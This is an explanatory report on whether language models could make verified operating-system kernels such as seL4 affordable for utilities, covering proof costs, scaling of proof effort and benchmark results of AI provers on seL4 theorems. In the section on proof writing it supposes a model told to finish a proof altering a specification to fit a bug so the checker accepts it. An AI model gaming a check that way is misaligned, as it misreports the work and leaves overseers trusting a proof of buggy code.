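# Whether AI-assisted proof engineering could make verified kernels economical for critical infrastructure

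## Verified kernels, and the forecast that AI will make them affordable

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege, so it can read and write all of a computer's memory, control every device, and start or stop any program. A verified kernel has a machine-checked mathematical proof that its code does what a precise description requires. The main example is seL4, a very small kernel from Sydney. In 2009, *seL4*, by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, presented what was to their knowledge the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. Few others exist, because specialists have had to spend years writing the proofs largely by hand. Companies that run power grids, water works and factories rarely use verified kernels. Since late 2025, several researchers have forecast that language models will make such proofs far cheaper. If they are right,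 verified kernels could become economical for these companies.

### What a kernel protects

Programs depend on the kernel for memory, processor time and access to hardware. A program that logs water pressure, for example, can read the pressure sensor only if the kernel allows it. The kernel also keeps programs apart. It fills in the page tables, which specify the memory each program may use, and the processor stops any program that tries to go outside those limits. No such barrier protects the machine from the kernel itself, so in a kernel "every single bug can potentially cause arbitrary damage" (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

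Linux and other mainstream kernels run device drivers, file systems and network code with full privilege, and mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), who co-authored the 2009 proof, applies the usual rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems have thousands of faults. He also counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

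A microkernel is a kernel reduced to a minimum, with drivers and services running outside it as ordinary isolated programs. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, roughly a thousandth the size of a conventional kernel. Small size helps, but Heiser notes that three commercial microkernel-based systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have all had critical vulnerabilities.

Suppose a controller in an electrical substation runs a protection program, which opens a circuit breaker when the current on a line goes too high. It also runs an Ethernet driver, a logger and a program that lets engineers change settings remotely. On a conventional kernel, the Ethernet driver runs with full privilege, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can overwrite the protection program or command the breaker directly. On seL4, the driver is a separate program that holds a few capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each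 grant one kind of access to one object. It might hold one for the network card and another for a shared buffer. An attacker who takes over the driver can drop or corrupt network traffic, but cannot access the protection program's memory.

Isolation can cover processor time as well. Heiser describes a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 of them. If an Ethernet driver could seize the processor whenever packets arrived, a flood of traffic might make the loop miss its deadline. seL4 can hold the driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the loop four fifths of the processor when it needs one fifth. (The version of seL4 with these time budgets does not yet have a finished proof; Heiser expects one in 2027.)

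An operator could get this without rewriting all its software. A water company could leave its old reporting software on Linux, inside a virtual machine that seL4 isolates from the program that doses chlorine. In the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2026), Ihor Kuz of Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4, describes a factory where one program runs a machine, another stops it when a person comes too near, and isolation keeps faults in the first from disabling the second.

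Isolation does not prevent misuse of access that the designer granted on purpose. If the remote-settings program is allowed to change the current at which the breaker opens, an attacker with an engineer's password can change it too, even if the kernel works as specified.

### One kernel operation and its proof

Klein and colleagues show scheduling, the choice of which program runs next, at three levels of detail. The operation is small enough to follow from description to code.

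The top level is the abstract specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. Scheduling takes only a few lines to specify. The scheduler switches to any thread (one running strand of a program) that is ready to run, or else to the idle thread, which does nothing. The specification doesn't mention priorities or queues, so the implementation can decide how to choose.

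One level down, the design specifies how the kernel chooses a thread. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority. It searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, removes any thread it finds that is not ready, and switches to the first one that is. If it finds none, it switches to the idle thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

What has to be proved is refinement: every behaviour of the more detailed description must be one that the more abstract description allows. Write σ for a state of the abstract specification, s for a state of the detailed one, and R(σ, s) for the statement that the two match. The proof has to show, for every operation:

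If R(σ, s) holds and the detailed operation can take s to s′, then the abstract operation can take σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two descriptions start in matching states, they then stay matched through any number of operations. For the scheduler, the main thing to prove is that whenever the detailed version switches to a thread, that thread is in the abstract version's set of ready threads.

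This is nearly easy for the scheduler's own few lines, but most of the labour goes into invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every kernel operation. If each queue is a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, one invariant might be that every backward pointer leads to the right neighbour and every entry is a genuine thread record. Adding a thread briefly breaks this condition, and the code has to restore it. The proof also has to show that no other pointer operation in the kernel can damage the list, even in code unrelated to scheduling. It must also show that the queues agree with the threads' own records, because they duplicate information held there. If the two disagreed, a thread that was ready to run could be missing from every queue and never get a turn. Klein and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the properties in seL4's design-level proof concern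 the preservation of invariants.

People write these proofs in a proof assistant, which for seL4 is Isabelle/HOL. They write a proof script, a series of instructions such as splitting a case in two, applying an earlier result or using induction. A small trusted core, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects each step. More automatic methods handle only particular properties or limited numbers of states. Interactive proof avoids those limits but requires human ingenuity, which, according to the forecast, language models will supply.

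A proof checker also can't detect that a specification is too weak, and the scheduler is an example. Read literally, the abstract specification permits a kernel that always switches to the idle thread, so that the substation's protection program never runs. seL4 avoids this because its design level fixes the priority order and its C code is proved to follow the design, but someone still had to write that design and judge that it was the right one.

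### seL4's chain of proofs

The scheduler's three levels are in the middle of a longer chain, with statements about security above them and the machine code that the processor runs below them.

| Layer | What it describes | What the proof connecting it to the next layer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Which programs may read, change or obstruct what | The abstract specification enforces them, if the system's set-up meets certain requirements |
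| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does | The design never does anything the abstract specification excludes |
| Design (the "executable specification") | Data structures and algorithms | The C code never does anything the design excludes |
| C code | The source text that programmers wrote | The compiled binary behaves as the C code does in the proof's model of C |
| Binary | The instructions in memory | None: the hardware is an assumption |

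The proofs linking the abstract specification to the C code establish functional correctness, meaning the code behaves as specified in every case the model covers. This also rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overruns and null pointer dereferences, because a kernel with one of these bugs would violate its specification and the proof would fail.

Functional correctness does not show that the specification itself is good, so a security layer adds proofs of integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation), confidentiality (it cannot read or infer data without authorisation) and availability (it cannot deny other programs their resources). Many such properties need to be proved only once, for the compact abstract specification, and refinement then extends them to the C code.

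Confidentiality is harder to prove because a kernel can follow its abstract specification and still leak secrets. For example, a scheduler could choose among the ready threads according to a secret number. The specification would allow every choice, but a program watching the pattern could work out the secret. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues nonetheless proved in *seL4* that information flow is secure for the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C, though their proof does not cover leaks through timing.

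At the lower end, the problem is the compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions. The seL4 team uses GCC, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. Instead of verifying GCC, the team built tools to prove that each compiled kernel's instructions match the C code, using the same interpretation of C as the other proofs. A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behaviour would make this proof fail.

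A further proof, which matters a good deal for the substation, covers start-up. The security theorems don't hold if, for example, the designer has given two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. On some configurations, the designer can use a small language called capDL to specify what each program may access, and a verified start-up program then sets up the system to match.

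According to the seL4 project's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. This is the project's own tally, but the project also reports defects in the multicore version, the virtualisation extensions for Intel processors and the start-up code, which the proofs do not cover. Much the same people wrote and tested both the verified and the unverified code, so it is hard to attribute the difference to their skill alone. CompCert, a verified C compiler, provides outside evidence. The project cites researchers who, as of early 2011, had spent about six years of processor time testing it with randomly generated programs. Its development version was the only compiler they tested that they could not get to produce wrong code.

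### The forecast

The clearest statement of the forecast is *Prediction*, a short essay of 8 December 2025 by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025). Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the damage. His example is seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years to verify. Language models were by then getting good at writing proof scripts under expert guidance, and he extrapolated to full automation "in the next few years".

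Kleppmann also argued that proof is unusually well suited to language models because hallucinations do no harm when a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He added that the spread of AI-written code raises the demand for proof, since nobody wants to review all that code by hand. He expected the difficulty to shift to writing specifications, which he thought far quicker than writing proofs, and eventually to culture, because engineers would be slow to notice that the method had become practical.

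In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a bolder forecast that far larger systems would soon be verified, but he warned about specifications written by AI. Irving also worked with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt on an expert survey. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) is about whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, takes a similar view to Kleppmann's, that coding agents may make proof feasible for many infrastructure components where it previously wasn't.

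Later evidence supports Kleppmann's general claim. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found long-hidden bugs in the process. A month later Keles (2026) judged in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had already made formal verification mainstream, though he added that verified systems can still have bugs. Neither paper settles whether AI will make verified kernels affordable. Proving security properties of a library is a narrower task than verifying the full behaviour of a kernel, where one invariant can involve every function.

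For the forecast to hold for a substation or a water works, four things have to be true.

1. Kernel proofs must become much cheaper, by enough to change a budget. A model that finishes easy lemmas while experts still find the invariants would save little. On size, at least, kernels are promising candidates. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as the lower-risk bet, using AI tools on widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, and seL4 is a small fraction of that.

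2. The saving must reach ports and whole systems. A port adapts a kernel, and its proofs, to another processor architecture, and a proof for one processor is of limited use to an operator whose equipment contains another. The operator also depends on drivers, network code and the control program itself. Anjana Rajan of Atalanta, in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit, warns that each component may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole stays unpredictable.

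3. Specifications and generated proofs must deserve trust. Kleppmann calls the risk of losing something in translation between ordinary language and formal language manageable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write from inside a verification company and are more worried: in their view the bottleneck has already moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. The danger grows if one model writes the code, the specification and the proof. All three can then agree with each other and still be wrong about the breaker.

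4. The cost of proof must be what keeps operators away. There is an obvious reason to doubt this one. seL4 and its proofs are open source, so a utility that wanted them today would pay nothing for the proving. Heiser blames the slow uptake on the kernel's bareness (it comes without a file system, networking or drivers) and on the scarcity of people who can design systems on top of it. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 agrees that AI is lowering the barrier to entry, but in his own Summit abstract he argues that progress depends far less on stronger proofs than on attention to adoption. Many attacks never touch the kernel anyway. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes one that came through a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication, and a verified kernel would have let that attacker in like anyone else with a working login.

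## What the seL4 proof cost when people wrote it

Kleppmann put the effort for the seL4 proof at 20 person-years (a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year). Members of the seL4 team have also published figures of 11, 12, 22.7 and 25. The figures all describe the same 2005–2009 project and differ mainly in what they include.

### From 11 person-years to 25

Klein and colleagues give the most detailed account:

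| Activity | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing the kernel and writing a prototype | 2 |
| Writing the C code | 0.2 |
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Design specification | 0.2 |
| Proof that the design refines the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The lowest figure, 11 person-years, covers only the two refinement proofs. Adding the specifications and tools brings it to 20.5, usually rounded to 20, and adding the kernel's design and code brings it to 22.7. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, counts about 25 for everything, including documentation, which looks like an earlier, rounder estimate. Slides from NICTA (2009), the institute where the team worked, list 12 person-years for verification and 10 for frameworks, each one person-year more than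 in the later account. Klein and colleagues call even the later figures "rough, conservative estimates". The team counted effort week by week only for some of the proofs it added afterwards.

The usual figure of 200,000 lines of proof also needs correcting. In a blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser complains that other researchers keep misquoting it, because software generated some of those lines and people wrote 165,000. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C (Heiser counts 8,500). According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 of these and left out 1,200 lines of start-up code.

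The claim that seL4 took half a person-day per line comes from these numbers. At 220 working days a year, 20 person-years is 4,400 person-days, or 0.51 person-days for each of the 8,700 lines of code. Counting only the 11 person-years of refinement proof gives 0.28 person-days per line, a little over two hours. Those 11 person-years produced 165,000 lines of finished proof, about 68 lines per person per day.

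All this work covered only the middle of seL4's chain of proofs, from the abstract specification to the C code. Klein and colleagues report another 4.1 person-years for the security proofs, 2 for the compiled binary, 2 for linking the capDL language to the abstract specification and 0.4 for a fast route through the message-passing code. That brings the total to 29 person-years for specifications, tools and proofs. The security proofs took little effort for what they establish because the team could work on the short abstract specification. Proving integrity took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is a tenth of what it would have taken directly on the C code.

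### Where the time went

The table lists only half a person-year for the specifications. The abstract specification took four months. The design specification took three, but only because the team had already written the design as a program in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle. That program took 2 person-years, which Klein and colleagues count as kernel development. Counting it as specification instead brings the specification total to 2.5 person-years.

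Proving invariants took about 6.4 person-years, or 80% of the work on the first refinement, while showing that the design matched the abstract specification took 1.6. The second refinement, down to C, needed few new invariants. The team had deliberately made the design low-level, so it had settled most of the hard questions before reaching the C code.

The team spent some of its time changing the specification, design and code it was verifying. During the first refinement it made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the design. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. One involved a check on the interrupt controller, which returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with zero. The team also made 54 changes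 to the C code purely to make the proof easier.

Nobody recorded how long these changes took, so the 11 person-years include an unknown amount of time spent on them. Klein and colleagues say that the freedom to rearrange code, in discussion with the kernel's designers, was essential to finishing in the time available. An AI agent verifying a fixed kernel would not have that freedom.

A second team could skip most of the 9 person-years spent on frameworks and tools, which include libraries of facts about fixed-size machine numbers that are useful for any kernel. Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same method, would take 6 person-years, or 8 including the kernel itself. For an organisation considering a new verified kernel, that estimate is a fairer baseline than 20 person-years, though it is the team's forecast of its own productivity and assumes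 people with its experience.

### Why bigger kernels cost disproportionately more

An average per line is a poor guide to how much work a larger kernel would take. In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) reports a study that he and five colleagues first published in 2015. They took 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from six projects totalling more than 215,000 lines of proof. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 proof. They measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to state it, including every definition that those rely on. They measured the length of its proof in lines, including the proofs of any other lemmas it uses. In all six projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size.

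The number of proofs can grow faster than the kernel because someone has to show that each operation preserves each invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 15 invariants needs 150 proofs. A kernel twice as large might have 20 operations and 30 invariants, and so need 600.

The fitted curve for one seL4 project, the proof of the abstract specification's invariants, shows the effect with real numbers. If s is the size of the statement, then

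lines of proof ≈ 0.04325s² − 4.399s + 100.4

The project's final theorem has a size of 949, for which the curve gives about 34,900 lines of proof. The actual proof has 32,214. For a statement half that size, the curve gives about 7,750 lines, so this doubling in statement size multiplies the proof length by 4.5, compared with 4 if proof length grew exactly as the square of statement size.

The curve fits well, but only after the researchers drop definitions that a statement mentions and its proof never uses. R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, then lies between 0.69 and 0.94 across the six projects. The researchers can drop these definitions only once the proof exists, which is too late for budgeting. With the raw count, R² falls as low as 0.15, in the confidentiality project, where a cluster of lemmas mentioned the whole abstract specification but didn't use it in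 their proofs. The curves also differ too much between projects to estimate a new one from any of them. The 15,018 lemmas are far from independent observations, because lemmas in the same project share much of their proofs.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, found that person-weeks rose in proportion to lines of proof in the seL4 work (R² of 0.914). Combined with the earlier result that lines of proof grow with the square of the specification's size, this suggests that effort does too, though the paper concedes that the two studies measured different things. It also cites a later study of Isabelle's public archive of proofs, in which a quadratic relationship fitted well for only about 50 of some 200 entries. Software verification was prominent among the best fits, which gives some support for applying the relationship to kernels.

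The figures Heiser collected for *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* allow a rough check between systems. SeKVM, verified software for running virtual machines, has 1,700 lines of specification and 24,000 lines of proof, while seL4 has 4,900 and 165,000. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long, so if proof length grows with the square of specification length, its proof should be 8.3 times as long. It is actually 6.9 times as long. CertiKOS, a verified kernel from Yale, fits badly, with 95,000 lines of proof for only 1,400 lines of specification. The square law is no more than a reasonable rule of thumb for kernels like seL4.

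If the quadratic rule holds, a kernel with twice seL4's specification would need 44 person-years of refinement proof, compared with 11 for seL4. Matichuk expects that a system of 100,000 lines of code, about ten times seL4's size, would need tens of millions of lines of proof. Even if AI cut the cost of each line of proof tenfold, the same budget would cover a specification only about 3.2 times as large, since 3.2 squared is about 10.

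### Why a microkernel is hard to split

Engineers usually deal with this kind of growth by dividing a system into modules. Suppose that verifying a specification of size S takes cS² person-years, where c is a constant. If engineers divide the specification into k equal, independent modules, each takes c(S/k)² person-years, and all k together take cS²/k. Four such modules would reduce seL4's 11 person-years to 2.75.

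That is the best case, and *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* lists several reasons why no real system would reach it. Each module needs a specification of how it interacts with the others, so the modules' specifications add up to more than the original. If that made each of the four specifications 50% longer, the effort would rise from 2.75 to 6.2 person-years. Someone would still have to prove that the modules work together as the whole system should. Modules also differ in size. If one held 70% of the specification and three others held 10% each, the total would be 5.7 person-years even without any overhead, nearly all of it for the largest module.

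seL4 is close to being all big module. Heiser half-jokingly calls a microkernel the "black gunk" that remains once its designers have moved everything easy outside, and what remains is interdependent. When seL4 deletes an object to reuse its memory, for instance, nothing else in the kernel may still refer to it, so the proof has to take account of threads, page tables and the records of who holds which capability. One change to capabilities that touched less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

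The seL4 group's file system, BilbyFS, provides some evidence that modular code takes less work to verify. The group wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct. Heiser reports in another blog post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), that verifying two BilbyFS operations took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. But the two operations total only 500 lines, and Heiser attributes part of the difference to Cogent.

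In April 2025, Heiser did not expect anyone to verify a kernel truly like seL4 at much lower cost any time soon. He was writing about modular designs and automatic solvers and did not consider language models.

### Compared with conventional development

seL4 cost less per line than conventional high-assurance software. The usual standard for comparison is the Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies the security of products at seven levels. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for level 6, and put seL4 at $362 per line, counting all 22.7 person-years of work. seL4 also has a formal link between its design and its code, which even level 7 does not require. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* reports that Green Hills, which makes the INTEGRITY kernel, quoted about $1,000 per line for its own high-assurance microkernel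 in the mid-2000s.

The comparison is slightly biased toward seL4, because the Green Hills figure includes evaluation and certification and the $362 does not. Older versions are much more biased. NICTA's slides compared $6 million for seL4 with $87 million for level 6, which implies $10,000 per line. The team's 2009 paper gave the same rate, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo". At $1,000 per line, the $87 million becomes $8.7 million. Heiser now claims only that the effort was no higher than for traditional high-assurance code, and adds that such effort makes sense only for software that many systems can reuse.

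seL4 was expensive compared with good ordinary engineering. The common estimate for embedded systems, about five times the cost, appeared in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* in 2017 and rests on the figures from 2014. Those compare seL4's 20-odd person-years with 4 for the same amount of code without a proof. The 4 person-years are an estimate that the program SLOCCount calculated from the number of lines of code, not a measurement of a real project.

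The ratio is lower when seL4 is compared with a real kernel, Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from Karlsruhe that took about 6 person-years. seL4 took 3.8 times as much effort in total, or 2.3 times without the reusable tools, which is in line with the factor of two to three that Heiser gave in 2016. The team estimated that a second kernel would take 8 person-years, twice SLOCCount's estimate of 4. None of these ratios includes work after release, such as finding bugs in an unverified kernel or keeping a verified kernel's proofs up to date.

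### How much of the work was proof writing

If a language model had done the 11 person-years of refinement proof without human effort, seL4 would still have taken 11.7 person-years, about half the original total, mostly to build tools that did not yet exist. A second kernel would save proportionally more. If its design, code and specifications took as long as seL4's did, it would need about 2.7 person-years instead of 8, which is less than SLOCCount's estimate for the same kernel without any proof.

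But the 11 person-years included thinking of each invariant, which had to be true and strong enough to be useful, as well as proving that every operation preserves it. Klein and colleagues do not separate the two tasks, so we can't tell from their figures how much work a model would save if it could write proofs only for invariants that people supplied.

When a proof failed, someone also had to decide whether the code, the specification or the invariant was wrong, which a proof checker cannot do. In 34 cases during the C proof, the team kept the code and changed the specifications to include a restriction the code imposed, such as the maximum size of an address-space identifier. Those changes were right, because users needed to know about the limits. A model told to finish the proof could change a specification in the same way to fit a bug, and the proof checker would accept the result.

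## How well language models prove seL4's existing theorems

seL4's proofs are public, so researchers can test a language model on work that people have already finished. They delete the proof of one theorem, keep its statement and everything that comes before it, and ask the model to fill the gap. In 2024 GPT-4 proved 27% of the theorems in the first test of this kind. By July 2026 a much smaller model, working with a search program, had proved about 78% of a larger set. But these were mostly theorems with short proofs. They hold only 36% of the lines of proof that people wrote for the set, so the saving in labour would be much smaller than the success rate suggests.

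### One theorem and two failed proofs

The seL4 theorem `cap_swap_valid_objs` is about swapping two capabilities. If the kernel has no dangling pointers (pointers to objects that no longer exist) and each capability is valid in its new place, the swap creates none. Its proof is a small example of showing that an operation preserves an invariant, the kind of proof that took most of the effort in seL4's first refinement.

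In Isabelle the theorem has the form {P} C {Q}, known as a Hoare triple: if P holds before operation C runs, then Q holds afterwards. A person proved it in three steps:

1. Replace `cap_swap` with its definition, a sequence of smaller operations.
2. Apply `wp`, a command that starts from Q and works backwards through the sequence, finding what must hold before each operation. The author gave `wp` an existing lemma about writing a single capability, and alternated it with a simplifying command until nothing was left to prove.
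3. End with `done`.

Commands such as `wp` are called tactics. After each one, Isabelle reports an error or lists the remaining subgoals, which together make up the proof state. The model succeeds if Isabelle accepts every step and no subgoals remain. Researchers also reject any script with a placeholder such as `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on this theorem with web search turned off. Both models recognised that it came from seL4 and chose some sensible tactics, but neither proved it. One expanded the definition correctly, then ran `wp` without naming the lemma and left seven subgoals unproved. The other cited a lemma, `hoare_seq_ext`, that is not in the library. The models were given Isabelle's error messages for several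 more rounds, but the new attempts also failed.

### From GPT-4 to trained search

Zhang, Lu and Duan (*Selene*, 2024) ran the first of these tests. They collected 5,464 seL4 lemmas, leaving out any with a proof longer than 20 lines, and tested models on a sample of 340. GPT-4 was given each lemma with five worked examples and had to write the whole proof without seeing any proof states. It proved 70 lemmas with one try each and 92 (27%) with five. When the researchers added a similar lemma to the prompt and let GPT-4 correct a failed proof once, using Isabelle's error message, the total rose to 111 (33%).

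Checking a model's proof inside the full seL4 project could take tens of minutes, because Isabelle had to rebuild much of what surrounded the lemma. Zhang, Lu and Duan moved each lemma into its own small environment, which usually cut the time to a few minutes or less.

*FVEL* (2024) supplied a much larger dataset, FVELER, with 29,125 seL4 theorems and the proof state at each step. The researchers used most of it to fine-tune, or further train, small existing models. The models still wrote each whole proof in one go, and the best one proved 88 of 1,077 test theorems, or 8%.

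In February 2026 a system called AutoReal did much better with a model of 7 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first had a language model explain what each of about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs did to the proof state and how it helped. They then trained AutoReal to write proofs with such an explanation after every step. They wanted the model to keep track of the proof state without consulting Isabelle along the way.

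AutoReal attempted every theorem in ten files, one from each of the seL4 project's ten categories of proof. It proved 341 of the 660 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 tries per theorem, and 37% with five tries.

The extra tries helped because small choices can decide whether a proof works. For one lemma about confidentiality, a failed attempt expanded several definitions at once, included irrelevant steps and ended with `done` while subgoals remained. A successful attempt expanded much the same definitions but stopped Isabelle from splitting every "if" into separate cases. An automatic tactic could then finish the proof.

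He and colleagues' system, Stepwise, consults Isabelle throughout. They trained its model on 181,887 pairs, each consisting of a proof state and the step that a person took next. To prove a new theorem, Stepwise repeats a cycle:

1. The model reads a proof state and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries them. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, a repair program substitutes the real names closest to it in spelling. If the tactic doesn't fit, the program tries the same lemmas with other common tactics.
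3. Other programs discard any resulting state that duplicates an earlier one, or that has a counterexample and so cannot be proved.
4. Stepwise ranks the remaining states by how probable the model considered the steps leading to them, and continues from the best ones. Researchers call this best-first search.

If the search runs out of budget, Stepwise hands its 16 most promising states to Sledgehammer, an older tool that passes subgoals to automatic theorem provers.

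The filtering in the third step can remove a lot of useless work. For a theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model suggested 8,445 proof steps, and the filters eliminated about three quarters of them. He et al. found that searching for counterexamples saved effort but did not directly raise the success rate.

The researchers tested Stepwise on the 3,044 FVELER theorems held back from training, some of which were no longer valid. Its best version proved 2,167, about three quarters of the valid ones. They report the rate as 77.6%, but their analysis of failures lists 692 unproved theorems, which would make it 75.8%.

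Sledgehammer, which uses no language model, proved 1,124 of the theorems (40%) on its own, so Stepwise's advantage over existing automation was about 37 percentage points.

Most of the improvement over *FVEL* seems to come from how Stepwise uses its model, since both systems fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on the same collection of proofs. When He and colleagues reran *FVEL*'s method on their test theorems, it proved 7.8%. With Stepwise's search, the fine-tuned model proved about 60% even without Sledgehammer, but Mistral-7B without fine-tuning proved none.

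### Long proofs and proofs about C

All these systems did worse on theorems that had taken people more lines to prove. In the 2024 test, GPT-4, with five tries, proved 52% of the theorems whose original proof was one line, 12.5% of those with two to six lines, and one of the 59 with seven to twenty. (These figures leave out 38 theorems with proofs in a different style.) Stepwise proved about 20% of the 393 theorems with proofs of more than ten lines, which is a large improvement but leaves some 300 of the longest proofs for people to write. The 341 proofs that AutoReal found had only 670 steps in total, about two each.

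AutoReal's results also varied with what the theorem was about:

| Category of proof | Theorems proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How kernel calls affect a capDL description of the system | 89 of 123 | 72% |
| Integrity | 47 of 84 | 56% |
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 57 of 105 | 54% |
| The design refines the abstract specification | 26 of 55 | 47% |
| Confidentiality | 101 of 233 | 43% |
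| The C code refines the design | 13 of 46 | 28% |
| Four smaller categories together | 8 of 14 | 57% |

Among the large categories, success was lowest on proofs about C code, which took 3 of the 11 person-years spent on seL4's original refinement proofs. The sample has only one file per category, so the exact order may not mean much. But C proofs are also likely to be harder in practice because trying thousands of alternatives is slow. According to He and colleagues, Isabelle can take more than a minute to process a single step in that part of seL4.

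Stepwise failed to prove 241 theorems in one test group, after trying 7.77 million steps on them, or about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 70% of those steps. About 61% of the errors came from names, mostly of lemmas, that did not exist in that context, and another 18% came from tactics that did not fit the subgoal.

Among 451 failures for which He and colleagues recorded the depth, 96% went more than ten steps deep, and nearly a third went beyond 60. They think these searches were making real progress until they ran out of budget. But the searches could also have been wandering, since many legal steps need not bring a proof closer to completion. Some failures were not due to the system. In 23 of the 241, the search reached a state with a genuine counterexample, probably because the dataset had lost an assumption that the theorem needed.

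### What people had already done for the models

The scores from 27% to 78% come from different tests. Stepwise also tried the 2024 test's prompting method, now with GPT-4o, on the FVELER theorems and proved 5.6% of them. That suggests FVELER is considerably harder than the sample of 340, and that Stepwise's lead over GPT-4-era prompting is larger than the gap between 27% and 78%.

AutoReal's score is hard to place because the system received more help. Along with each theorem, its developers supplied the definitions and lemmas that appeared in the human proof. They did this deliberately, to test whether the model could build a proof when an engineer had already found the right material. On the 105 theorems about abstract invariants, the help made a large difference:

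- The original model proved 1 theorem.
- With the lemmas and definitions but no special training, it proved 6.
- With training but no lemmas or definitions, it proved 24.
- With both, it proved 57.

More than half of AutoReal's successes in that file depended on someone picking out the relevant facts. Finding them is a substantial part of the work in a project with tens of thousands of lemmas. In 2024, the same kind of help raised GPT-4's single-try success rate on one-line proofs from 42% to 53%. Stepwise had to find suitable lemmas itself, without the list from the existing proof.

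Even Stepwise had access to a library that people had written for these proofs. In the example about swapping capabilities, the lemma about writing one capability already covered the difficult part. The human proof of `hv_inv_ex`, a theorem about handling memory faults, is a single compound command because it also draws on several lemmas about exactly the operations involved. Stepwise didn't use those lemmas and rebuilt the argument in 29 steps. Isabelle accepted the result, but an engineer repairing that proof later would have to understand 29 steps instead of one command.

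The theorems in these tests are small because people had already broken large ones into pieces. They had chosen the invariants, found which lemmas would be useful and stated each one correctly. The theorems are also true, apart from a few damaged in extraction, so filling gaps in a finished proof never requires working out whether a failure means a bug in the kernel.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

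The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so a language model's initial training probably included some of them. Fine-tuning deliberately adds more. AutoReal's developers and He and colleagues both kept the proofs of their test theorems out of the fine-tuning data, but that does not remove close copies of those proofs.

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without presenting it as a problem. Its system finds existing proofs that resemble the current task and shows parts of them to a language model. The system proved a theorem called `akernel_invs` after retrieving `akernel_invs_det_ext`, whose statement differs only in a technical annotation about types and whose human proof is identical. To guard against leakage, the system excluded the target theorem from its search, but it did not exclude `akernel_invs_det_ext`.

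Finding a near-identical theorem helps someone maintaining seL4, who can reuse its proof. It is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a new kernel, where no such match exists. Stepwise's test has the same weakness, because *FVEL* divided most of the theorems between training and testing at random, so a theorem in the test set could easily have a near-identical one in the training set.

The dataset includes 852 theorems from three parts of the project that were left out of the fine-tuning data. Stepwise proved 69.8% of the valid ones, compared with 79.8% in one of the two randomly chosen groups. The 852 theorems may be no harder in themselves, although *FVEL* calls them "test-hard", because Sledgehammer, which had not been fine-tuned, proved about the same share of them (40.9%) as of that random group (40.5%). The ten-point drop is therefore a rough indication of how much Stepwise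 gained from training on theorems from the same parts of the project as those it was tested on. A new kernel would be even less familiar, since these three parts still use seL4's own definitions and libraries.

Memorisation from initial training is harder to measure. About 94% of AutoReal's successful proofs differed from the human versions. For Stepwise, only 16.7% of the one- and two-line proofs were identical to the originals, and longer proofs were less similar. He and colleagues argue that a model reproducing memorised proofs would have matched the originals closely at every length. But there are more ways to write a long proof than a short one, so similarity might fall even if the model had memorised the main idea.

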